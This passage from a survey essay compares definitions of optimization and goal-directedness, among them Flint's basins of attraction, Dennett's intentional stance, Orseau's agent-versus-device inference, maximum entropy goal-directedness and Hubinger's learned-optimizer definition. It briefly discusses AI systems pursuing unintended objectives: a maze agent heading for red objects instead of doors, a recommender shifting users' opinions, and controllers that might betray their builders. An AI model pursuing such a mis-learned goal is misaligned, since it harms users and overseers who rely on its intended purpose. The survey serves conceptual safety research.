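Entropy is a harder case. Flint argues that the universe doesn't optimize for disorder, or does so only very weakly, because nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set would be almost as large as the basin. But if configurations are counted this way, the metal bar doesn't qualify either, because nearly all the microscopic arrangements with a given total energy have an almost uniform temperature. The bar qualifies only if each temperature pattern counts once, however many arrangements of atoms produce it.

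Counting microscopic states would exclude every closed system. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states can't lead to the same later state. Eight starting states of a closed system, for example, always lead to eight different later states, so no basin can shrink into a smaller target set. Flint suggests assuming an outside source of power, or requiring convergence only up to some time limit. Both suggestions account for sealed systems eventually running down, but a time limit doesn't solve the reversibility problem.

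A better reply is that only part of a system has to converge. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, describes three ways in which an agent can reduce the entropy of something else without breaking the laws of physics:

- It can release waste heat into the surroundings.
- It can measure the thing and store the result, which moves the uncertainty into its own memory.
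- It can use information that it already has.

For example, a robot may already have a record of which side of a coin is facing up. If it turns the coin over only when the record is tails, the coin always ends up heads. The coin and record together had two possible states before, and they still have two afterward, because the record preserves the coin's original position.

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) had already argued that a goal-reaching system must pass information about its starting state to something outside the agent. Samengo concluded that whether a physical system is goal-directed can depend on what the observer defines as the agent. Similarly, an observer using Flint's definition can count the ball's resting place as the target and ignore the warmed air, but then has to decide which parts of the system matter.

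### Choosing the state space

The size of a basin also depends on which variables the observer includes. Suppose someone installs ten switches beside the valley, each of which springs back to "off" as soon as anyone flips it. The system now has 1,024 times as many starting states but the same number of target states, so it seems to be a far more powerful optimizer, even though the ball rolls as before. Similarly, a program that only sets a variable to zero converges from 256 states if the variable has 8 bits, and from about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ if it has 64.

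Flint requires configurations to be physical, which rules out imaginary variables but not these switches and memory cells. Choosing the simplest adequate state space would help, although observers may disagree about which is simplest. It seems better to report each kind of convergence separately. The switches settle into their own positions, and the range of the ball's positions narrows by the same amount with or without them. The zeroing program still looks just as impressive on paper when reported this way, and as with Yudkowsky's bits, we can learn little from a narrow result about how hard it was to achieve.

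### One-shot solvers and endless aims

Some programs solve optimization problems without converging step by step. To minimize (x² − 2)², a program could set the slope, 4x(x² − 2), equal to zero and solve for x algebraically, which gives 0, √2 and −√2. It would then compare the function's values at these points, which are 4, 0 and 0, and output √2 and −√2. This program has no current estimate to improve, and if someone overwrites a number halfway through the algebra, it will probably give a wrong answer. It seems not to optimize by Flint's test, although it solves the problem as well as gradient descent does.

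Flint's definition could be defended on the grounds that the memory cell for the answer might hold anything at the start and always holds the solution at the end. By that standard, a program that always outputs 7 would also converge from a large basin to a small target set. A solver running in a loop is a more convincing example because the next pass would correct most overwritten values, but the recovery comes from the loop, not from the algebra that finds the minimum. In Skalse's terms, the one-shot program is a solver, while Flint's definition mainly describes steerers.

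The definition also has trouble with aims that have no end point. A driver who wants to go ever faster has no target set, because a higher speed would always be better. Flint allows a similar case in the example of a person earning money, whose bank balance has no upper limit. One solution is to use a series of target sets, such as all states above 100 kilometers an hour, then all those above 110. The system then optimizes if it keeps entering higher sets and recovers when something slows it down. This effectively replaces the target set with an ordering, as in Yudkowsky's account, while keeping Flint's requirement of robustness.

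The reviewer who thought "despite perturbations" redundant had a more basic concern about applying the definition to AI. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, which takes learning as well as optimization. Worrying about "optimization risks" in Flint's sense would also mean worrying about pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different precautions. Flint does say that optimizing systems are a broader class than goal-directed agents. But none of the three scales measures the ability to learn about an unfamiliar world, though a system with that ability would usually be more robust.

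### Tests in the Game of Life

The Game of Life helps make these ideas precise because its rules are simple and it has no built-in boundary between agent and environment. Each cell in a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) matches some well-known patterns to Flint's examples. A block, a stable square of four live cells, corresponds to the bottle cap. A glider, which travels diagonally across the grid, corresponds to the satellite, since a collision can redirect it and it won't return to its old path. Neither counts as optimizing. An eater does, because it can destroy gliders that arrive along the right path and then recover its own shape, leaving the board otherwise empty. A hypothetical eater that moved around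 looking for patterns to destroy would correspond to the ball with a robot.

The formal definition replaces perturbations with contexts, which are a pattern's possible surroundings. A pattern is robust for a target set within a set of contexts if the board eventually enters the target set from every one of those contexts. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this is true. A context can include a later disturbance from the start, such as a glider that will hit the pattern after 50 steps. But some changes that an outsider could make midway may have no equivalent in the initial context.

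On this definition, a pattern seems more like an optimizer if it succeeds in more contexts or has a smaller target set. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* leaves open how to measure the size of either set. One could count the states or use the length of the shortest program that could produce them. The original version also counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few scattered cells added to it soon die. A correction withdrew this example because the same is true of the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would have qualified.

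The block is also a less clear case than the comparison with a bottle cap suggests. If someone deletes one of its four cells, the empty corner has exactly three live neighbors, so the cell comes back at the next step. The block therefore has a small basin of attraction for this kind of damage, but live cells placed next to it can destroy it, so whether it optimizes depends on which contexts we consider.

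The formal version also shows that robustness and retargetability may conflict, because a system that is easier to retarget on purpose may also be easier to retarget by accident. For example, patterns in the Game of Life can form a working computer. This computer is highly retargetable because changing its input is enough to change its output, but a stray glider that altered the input would also change its target.

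## Optimization as the description that predicts best

Both accounts so far leave choices to the observer, such as which baseline or state space to use, and those choices can decide whether a system counts as optimizing. A third account starts from the observer's task of predicting what the system will do. The observer can predict from the system's mechanism or by supposing that it has a goal, and on this account it makes sense to ascribe the goal if doing so gives better predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed this in 1971, and researchers have since developed formulas based on the idea to score goal-directedness, the degree to which a goal predicts a system's behavior.

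### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's moves. A player taking the physical stance traces the electrical activity through the machine until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but nobody could keep track of so many variables, so people mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns. It is easy, for example, to predict from physics that an unplugged computer will do nothing. A player taking the design stance assumes that every part works as intended and works through the program's instructions by hand. A player who can't do that either can still take the intentional stance and assume that the computer will make the best move available, given the goals and rules of chess and its information about the position.

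Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a player's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational opponent. The predictions don't depend on whether the machine "really" has beliefs and desires, because the calculation is the same if the player speaks of stored information and goal specifications instead. An opponent, a programmer and a repairer can each take a different stance toward the same computer without contradicting one another.

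*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the procedure more fully. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By default, the observer assumes that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. For example, an observer who knows nothing about mouse brains can predict that a mouse will go to the cheese if it sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another.

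The intentional stance often narrows the possibilities to a few rather than one. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Predictions from this stance can also fail when every circuit works. A program that overlooks some kind of attack will still blunder, and an opponent who assumes good play won't expect it.

### Lecterns, stones and thermostats

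An observer can attribute a goal to anything. In Dennett's example, an observer says that a lectern believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but Dennett rejects it because it adds no predictive power. The observer already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

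*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three more of Dennett's examples. Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, while the description that the stone wants to reach the ground needs a further explanation of why it takes that path. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. A strong game-playing program is at the other extreme. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a neural network that can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description that it wants to win at Go is very short. The intentional stance can therefore suit a system that does no planning.

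The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, explains what a goal can add to an account of behavior even when a mechanical explanation would also work. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensations. A physiologist would probably find nothing common to these episodes that is absent from the rest of the animal's behavior, so only the goal groups them together. A goal adds little to the description of a thermostat, because a single mechanism already accounts for everything it does.

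Dennett makes a related point by imagining improvements to the thermostat. The simple version could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. Suppose engineers gave it eyes that recognized shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition would make it harder to find another job for the same machinery, and at some point the description in terms of room temperature would be the only practical one. Dennett concludes that predictable behavior across many situations severely constrains what a system can be like inside, even though the definition mentions only behavior.

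### Observers who don't need the goal

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that how useful goals are for prediction depends on who is predicting. Martians with a superhuman knowledge of physics might predict people's behavior from their particles without needing goals, as engineers can predict a thermostat's behavior from its parts. It would be odd if people had beliefs and goals from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's.

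Dennett argues that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The Earthling overhears one side of a phone call, in which a woman learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and asks him to buy wine. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the car's entire journey, including where it has to slow down to avoid a collision.

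This is a good reason to think that the pattern exists, but the comparison between stances still depends on the observer. An observer with unlimited data and computing power would predict at least as well from physics as from goals. The intentional stance is better only when we also count a description's complexity against it, such as its length or the time it takes to work out its consequences. Whether a system optimizes then depends partly on how we measure that complexity. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the intentional stance as increasingly useful for predicting AI agents, but mathematicians have yet to agree on precise definitions of "goal" and "belief".

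### Stockfish and the ball

Yudkowsky's page *Optimization* (May 2026 version) calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process" and uses chess to show when the viewpoint helps. Predicting that Stockfish or the former world champion Magnus Carlsen will win is much easier than predicting either one's next move. Nobody can reliably predict a much stronger player's moves, because anyone who did could play just as well by making the predicted moves.

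The way to predict where a ball rolling down a complicated mountain will stop is to follow the slope and the ball's momentum from point to point until it gets stuck in a pit. An observer who assumed that the ball was choosing a quick route to the bottom and avoiding pits would predict wrongly. Stockfish's results, by contrast, are easier to predict from its goal than from its workings. Yudkowsky therefore considers Stockfish more of an optimizer than the ball, even though a program's workings can in principle be known in more detail than those of a ball subject to physical noise.

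The contrast depends on the shape of the mountain. In a smooth valley, predicting that the ball will end up at the bottom is accurate and easier than calculating its every swing. The ball is then a borderline case like the thermostat, because the mechanical rule is also short. Treating the ball as borderline fits the common reluctance to call it an optimizer better than Flint's definition, which includes it.

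Knowing a system's goal isn't enough to predict whether it will succeed. A beginner at chess wants to win as much as Carlsen does, so predicting the result also requires an estimate of each player's skill. Similarly, the mouse might want the cheese but have a poor sense of smell. A formal version of the intentional stance therefore has to allow for systems that pursue their goals badly.

### Bayes' rule between agents and devices

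Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. The system receives an input and returns an output at each step. An observer records both, then compares two families of descriptions.

One family consists of device descriptions, each of which maps past inputs and outputs directly to probabilities for the next output. The observer gives every description a weight in advance and takes the weighted average of the probabilities that they assign to the recorded outputs. This average, or mixture, is the likelihood of the record if the system is a device. In the other family, each description names an objective. The observer works out the best output in every situation for that objective and supposes that the system chooses it with probability 1 − ε and otherwise does something worse. Averaging over every error rate ε from 0 to 1, and then over all the objectives, gives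 the likelihood of the record if the system is an agent. If the two families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent and M_device are the two likelihoods.

The experiments used a small gridworld in which a triangle moved up, down, left or right among walls and four colored balloons. Device descriptions predicted each move using only the triangle's previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. The possible objectives were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. An experimenter could dictate the triangle's whole path, so the verdict depended only on its behavior.

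Suppose the triangle takes ten steps up a corridor toward one of the balloons, up is the only best move each time, and the cell in front always looks the same. The device family gives the first step a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, because each repetition supports the rule "keep going up". The product is 1/286. For the correct balloon, the agent family gives probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, with a product of 1/11. That balloon is one of four equally weighted objectives, and the other three contribute almost nothing, so the likelihood for the agent family is about 1/44. The probability that the triangle is an agent is about 87 percent, although a device that always went up would have moved in the same way. The agent family has an advantage here because it contains only four objectives, while there are more than 10¹⁴ possible fixed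 rules for a device.

The results for longer paths appear below as negative log likelihoods, −ln P, where P is the probability a family assigns to the path. A lower number means a better prediction. If two families' numbers differ by one, the family with the lower number assigns the path about 2.7 times the probability that the other does. The last column converts the difference into odds.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
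|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, about 300 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 900 to 1 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 100,000 to 1 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, about 100 billion to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

For wall-following, Orseau and colleagues report a probability that implies odds of only about 30 million to 1. Those odds don't match their likelihoods, but the conclusion is the same either way.

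Guessing at random among four moves would score 34.7 over 25 steps, so on the circular path the agent family does worse than guessing and the device family does far better. Over 100 steps, guessing would score 138.6, which is better than either family's score on the random path. Bayes' rule still gives a 92 percent probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, because the calculation assumes that one of the two families is right. A high probability of being an agent could likewise mean only that the available device descriptions were poor.

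The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it provides stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and getting there took many moves that could be predicted from the goal. The method therefore measures how much evidence there is for a goal, not how well the system pursues it.

The verdicts also depend on which goals the observer considers. On another path, the triangle headed toward the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. With one fixed goal, the agent family scored 92.1, much worse than the device family's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent family's score improved to 30.3 and the verdict reversed. The four objectives were all about balloons, so the experiment didn't test whether wall-following is better described as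 a simple rule or as an attempt to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues are probably right that the simple rule is the natural description, but the odds in the table don't show it.

A more general version would include every computer program in the device family and give shorter programs more weight. But one of those programs is a planner with a goal written into it. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to the description, however long the record grows, so the agent family can never gain more than a fixed advantage. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for the time they take to run. Because this penalty doesn't apply to the agent family's planning, everything may then start to look like an agent, so they also suggest a heavier penalty for complicated objectives. They accept that an observer can describe any physical system as an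 agent or as a device, and that the resulting probability partly reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with device descriptions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, works as follows:

1. Choose an objective and decide which of the system's outputs to treat as decisions.
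2. For each average level of success that some policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains exactly that level.
3. Calculate how well each of these policies predicts what the system does, compared with guessing uniformly among the available actions.
4. Take the score of the policy that predicts best.

Using the most random policies avoids assuming that a system is competent or that it has habits unrelated to the objective. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Another mouse could succeed just as often by getting the cheese every time it is on the right and 60 percent of the time it is on the left. But its policy is less random, with an average entropy of 0.49 bits per decision instead of 0.72, and the extra regularity has nothing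 to do with wanting cheese.

For a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form. Each action's probability is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β is a number called the rationality parameter. If β is zero, the policy is completely random. As β grows, the policy chooses the best action more and more reliably, and if β is negative, it favors worse actions. When there are several decisions in a row, the same formula works if U includes the value of what happens later, which an algorithm calculates backward from the final step. The measure is then

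MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n))],

where π_β(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action a that the system takes in situation s, n is the number of actions available, the sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system does.

In the mouse example, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-predicting policy has β = ln 2, which gives the cheese direction a weight of 2 and the other direction a weight of 1/2. It therefore goes toward the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, about −0.50. Guessing gives ln(1/2), about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum score of 0.69.

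A mouse that always went right would score zero for wanting cheese, because it would find the cheese only half the time, as often as a mouse moving at random. Its behavior is perfectly predictable, but the objective doesn't help predict it. A mouse that avoided the cheese with probability 0.8 would score 0.19, the same as one that sought it with the same probability. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as success, and note that a minus sign could mark the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

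Fitting β also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utilities, a problem that affected some of the measures of optimization in bits. If β were always 1, the average log probability for a mouse that always got the cheese would be −0.13, but it would rise to −0.018 if someone doubled the utilities. With a fitted β, doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the score unchanged. The score is also zero for any objective that the system can't affect. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one choice between two actions to 6.9 for ten such choices, so scores from problems of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

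Dennett would ascribe a goal to a system only if doing so predicted its behavior better than the practical alternatives, but this measure requires only that the goal predict better than chance. A thermostat that always turned the heating on when the room was cold and off when it was warm would get the maximum score for keeping the room near its setting, even though a two-line rule would predict its behavior equally well. The measure therefore can't distinguish a borderline case like the thermostat from a system like AlphaGo, whose mechanical description is enormous.

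### Searching for an unknown objective

An observer might not know which objective to test. For example, they might suspect that an online content recommender is influencing its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues handle such cases by searching a family of objectives and keeping the highest score. For the mouse, there are only three cases to check, since it can favor getting the cheese, favor missing it or be indifferent. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the objective, and gradient ascent can adjust the network and β together. This search might miss the best objective, so its result is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

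They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must score at least as high for some objective about tomorrow as it does for any objective about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting to see its effects. But the observer can't tell from a high score alone whether the system is pursuing tomorrow's state for its own sake or as a step toward something else.

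MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and its goal is the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. Thirty percent of the time, wind blows the agent one square farther up than its move would take it. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment, the agent followed policies that took the best action less and less often. In the other, it always acted optimally, but the researchers extended the goal from one square to as many as four. The objectives found by the search were neural networks that assigned a utility to each state.

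| Policy | Score for the true reward | Score for an objective found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness setting 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Randomness setting 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Randomness setting 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Randomness setting 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

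As expected, both scores fell toward zero as the actions became more random, since random behavior provides little evidence for any objective. More surprisingly, a small amount of randomness seems to have reduced the score for the true reward from the thirties to 2.4, while an objective found by search still scored 26.1. One likely reason is that the measure's model of an imperfect agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The policies in this experiment made random mistakes regardless of how serious they were, even next to the cliff, so the true reward may have been a poor predictor of their behavior.

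In the other experiment, extending the goal generally reduced the score for the true reward, although the score rose slightly when the goal grew from three squares to four. When a goal is easy to reach, many policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it. This resembles Yudkowsky's measure, in which an outcome gets few bits if many others are at least as good. The score for the objective found by search stayed between 32 and 36 because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. An objective that rewarded only those squares explained its behavior better than the true reward did. The measure can thus give a narrower goal a higher score than the goal a system was built for, and both goals would predict the same behavior until something blocked the nearest squares.

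When the goal was a single square, the search found an objective that scored lower than the true reward. If the neural network could represent the true reward, the search must have missed a better objective. The grid had 40 squares, and this problem could be more serious in larger environments.

### What the score depends on

The result depends heavily on which variables the objective can include. If it can include the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score on the objective of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on objectives about the text it produces. But if the observer leaves out a variable that the system optimizes, the score can be misleadingly low. The recommender might steadily change people's political opinions, for example, but score zero on every objective about how long they watch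 videos. A low score therefore means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

The calculation also requires finding out what would happen if other policies ran in the same environment, so recordings of a system's behavior aren't enough. Testing other policies is easy in CliffWorld but could be impossible in a hospital or a stock market. The calculation may also require too much computing in environments with many variables. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and leave open how serious this problem will be in practice.

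The score also covers only the situations the system encounters. Two policies that are identical except for their first action can get very different scores if that action leads them to different parts of the environment. If the cheese were always next to a lamp, "go to the cheese" and "go to the lamp" would predict a mouse's behavior equally well, and the score couldn't show which goal would still predict it after someone moved the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing systems under deliberate changes to their surroundings. They also think working out the algorithm inside a neural network could be more reliable than observing its behavior, though in 2024 they considered that research too immature to replace behavioral tests.

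Finally, a system could get a mediocre score because it doesn't fully use its abilities to pursue an objective or because those abilities are limited. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these possibilities by comparing a model's performance with what its measured capabilities would allow.

### Goals and beliefs together

Dennett's procedure ascribes beliefs as well as goals, and neither can be determined without the other. A mouse that runs away from the cheese might dislike cheese, or like cheese and be wrong about where it is. Which explanation we choose affects our prediction of what the mouse will do after someone shows it where the cheese is. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives the same score in both cases because it uses the real environment's connection between actions and outcomes and does not account for the mouse's mistaken beliefs.

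McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, combine a goal and an imagined environment into a single package. An observer may ascribe the package to a system if the system's behavior would be the best way to achieve the goal in that environment, whether or not the real world resembles it. Usually many packages fit the same behavior. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength because it reflects the observer's freedom in applying the intentional stance.

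Their approach leads to an unexpected rule for how the ascribed beliefs change over time. Suppose exactly one of two buttons, A and B, is correct, and a robot's goal is to press it at least once in two tries. If the robot starts out 60 percent sure of A, the best plan is to press A and then B. It gets no feedback from the first press, so ordinary reasoning would leave it 60 percent sure of A, and pressing B would look like a mistake. The second press makes sense if the observer ascribes to the robot the belief that the first press failed, which would mean B is correct. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the ascribed beliefs in this way for a system with no limits on its memory or reasoning. These beliefs help explain what the robot does next, but they aren't its best estimate of which button is correct.

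These methods all start from outward behavior. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo instead start from a model of the system's internal states and how they change. An observer proposes a goal and what each state represents, then checks whether the states change as a rational agent's beliefs should and whether the actions are the best ones given those beliefs. This shows whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent with what happens inside the system, but not whether it predicts better than other descriptions.

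## Optimization as a search carried out inside the system

On the fourth account, whether a system optimizes depends on what it computes, not on how well a goal predicts its behavior. The main argument for looking inside the system is that its outward effects can mislead, because some things raise an objective without optimizing it and some optimizers have no effect on the outcome they are working toward.

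### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

Filan offered a bottle cap and a liver as counterexamples to the idea that a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap meets this condition, but it is only a rigid object made by someone who wanted to keep water in a bottle.

Filan admitted that the cap isn't a very compelling example. A possible reply, in the spirit of Dennett, is that "rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any goal does. Filan was uneasy with this reply, because a system that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, should surely still count as an optimizer. The reply doesn't apply to the liver, which is complex and hard to describe. A person's income depends on their liver, and given how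 the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do differently that would make them much richer. Even so, it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes a bank balance, and better to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

Readers suggested several repairs. One was to say that the cap and the liver are at least products of optimizers, namely human designers and natural selection. Filan answered that, by the same test, the Earth's crust would be the product of something that optimized the number of Holiday Inns, since no Holiday Inns would exist without the crust. Another repair was to count the circumstances in which a system succeeds. A superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms would stay on the bottle even if people tried hard to remove it, but an ordinary cap wouldn't. This resembles Flint's robustness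 and has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how to count circumstances, and a boulder outperforms a person in plenty of them.

Filan's later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, gives examples of the opposite kind. It borrows a type of thought experiment named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In one such experiment, a woman decides to shoot a man and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. The chip never activates, so she seems responsible for the shooting even though she couldn't have avoided it.

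In Filan's version, a fairly good Go player imagines the results of various moves and plays the ones that make winning more likely. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind them, ready to take over if they play very badly, die or vanish. Suppose the player would win 60 percent of such games and Shin would win 99 percent. Removing the player would raise their side's chance of winning, so the definition Filan is attacking implies that the player isn't optimizing for a win and may even be optimizing for a loss. On Yudkowsky's measure, with Shin's play as the baseline, a win scores only about 0.01 bits. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the case better, at least when the opponent is weak.

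One reply was that a player who cared only about their side winning would let Shin play, so perhaps this player's real goal is to win unaided. But the player doesn't know Shin is there. The same commenter imagined someone who has spent their life in a room with a button. People outside have provided overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. An observer who looked only at results would conclude that the person wants to destroy paintings. As with the mouse that runs away from the cheese, the observer has to consider beliefs as well as goals.

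### Candidates, scores and a stored objective

Hubinger and colleagues avoid both kinds of counterexample by defining optimization in terms of a system's internal structure. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. An investigator therefore has to find candidates, scores and a stored objective inside the system. The Go player plausibly has all three, regardless of who is nearby, and the bottle cap has none. The person who compared possible designs for the cap was the optimizer. A network that classifies images generally isn't an optimizer either, although the training algorithm that produced it is.

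This definition is appealing because a system's mechanism seems to determine what it will do in untested situations. Suppose a training procedure rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" predict the same behavior during training. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might head for either. The training reward no longer affects what it does, so if it works by internal search, its stored objective determines which. An agent that searches for routes to red things could navigate the new maze expertly and still reach a red object instead of a door.

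The argument assumes that a system that searches will pursue a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in a footnote. They expect it to hold, but consider it unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for pursuing such an objective.

### A search and a table of its moves

A small game shows what the definition adds. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program chooses its move by following every possible sequence of moves to the end, scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and assuming that its opponent will always choose the best reply. With four counters left, taking one scores +1 because it leaves three, and the opponent then loses whatever they do. Taking two scores −1 because the opponent can take the remaining two and win. The program therefore takes one, as it also does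 when both moves score the same.

Suppose someone runs this program on every pile of up to five counters, records its moves in a table, and builds another program that only looks them up. Both programs make the same moves in every such game, so any measure based on outward behavior gives them the same score. But only the original program generates and scores candidates while it plays, because the lookup program uses the results of a search that finished before the game began.

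The programs differ once the rules change so that whoever takes the last counter loses. The programmer can adapt the search by reversing the sign of its scores.

| Counters left | Original search and table take | Search with scores reversed takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (loses) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 (loses against good play) | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 (loses against good play) |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |

Under the new rules, the adapted search wins from two, three or five counters. The old table takes both counters from a pile of two, which loses immediately, and a good opponent will also beat it from three and five. Correcting the table means changing three of its five entries, and a table for chess would need an enormous number of changes. The search can also play from a pile of seven, for which the table has no entry. But as long as the rules stay the same and the piles stay small, knowing which program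 is running doesn't help predict its moves.

Hubinger and colleagues use a similar contrast to ask what kind of system training will produce. A model that learns the output for each input separately, like the table, can never be a learned optimizer. Tic-tac-toe doesn't call for one, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. They expect search to become more worthwhile as situations become more varied. In their toy model, training has P bits of optimization to spend on N situations, each of which requires a different policy. Building a system that can perform x bits of search whenever it runs costs f(x) of those bits, and training divides the rest among the situations. The total for each situation is

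(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, each bit of search uses up 10 bits of training, and the system can perform at most 100 bits of search. With 5 situations, a system that never searches gets 200 bits in each, and one that searches as much as possible gets 100. With 100 situations, the first system gets only 10 bits in each, and the second still gets 100. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model makes many questionable assumptions. They also expect a penalty on running time to favor stored answers because they are quicker to use.

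### Selection and control

Demski objects that this definition covers selection, in which a process can try out its options, but excludes control, in which only one course of events takes place. In *Selection vs Control*, the standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has only one flight to hit its target. The missile may have a simple model of where the target is, but Demski guesses that it steers by fixed formulas instead of comparing possible routes. If so, it isn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, even if it uses a model to pursue a target.

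A thermostat stores a target temperature, but a more complicated one, with many sensors and ways to correct errors, might not store its target in any one place. Demski thinks of plants as very complex thermostats of this kind, which achieve complicated goals without an explicit target. On this view, systems start to resemble agents before they contain a search. A powerful controller without a search could still push the world in a harmful direction, but it would not explicitly plan to betray the people who built it.

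Selection and control often occur together. A chess program plays one game in which every move counts, so it is a controller. But it chooses each move by trying out many moves in its own model of the game, which is selection. The search can only be as good as the model, so a robot with a wrong map might find the shortest route on the map and still not reach its destination.

Demski couldn't make the distinction between selection and control exact. One idea was that selection requires perfect feedback on each option. But the usual method for training neural networks gets noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. A better idea was that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. But natural selection is a clear case of selection, and it has no final result that matters more than the steps before it. Demski also considered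 that selection and control might be two ways of analyzing systems rather than two kinds of system.

### Direct and amortized optimization

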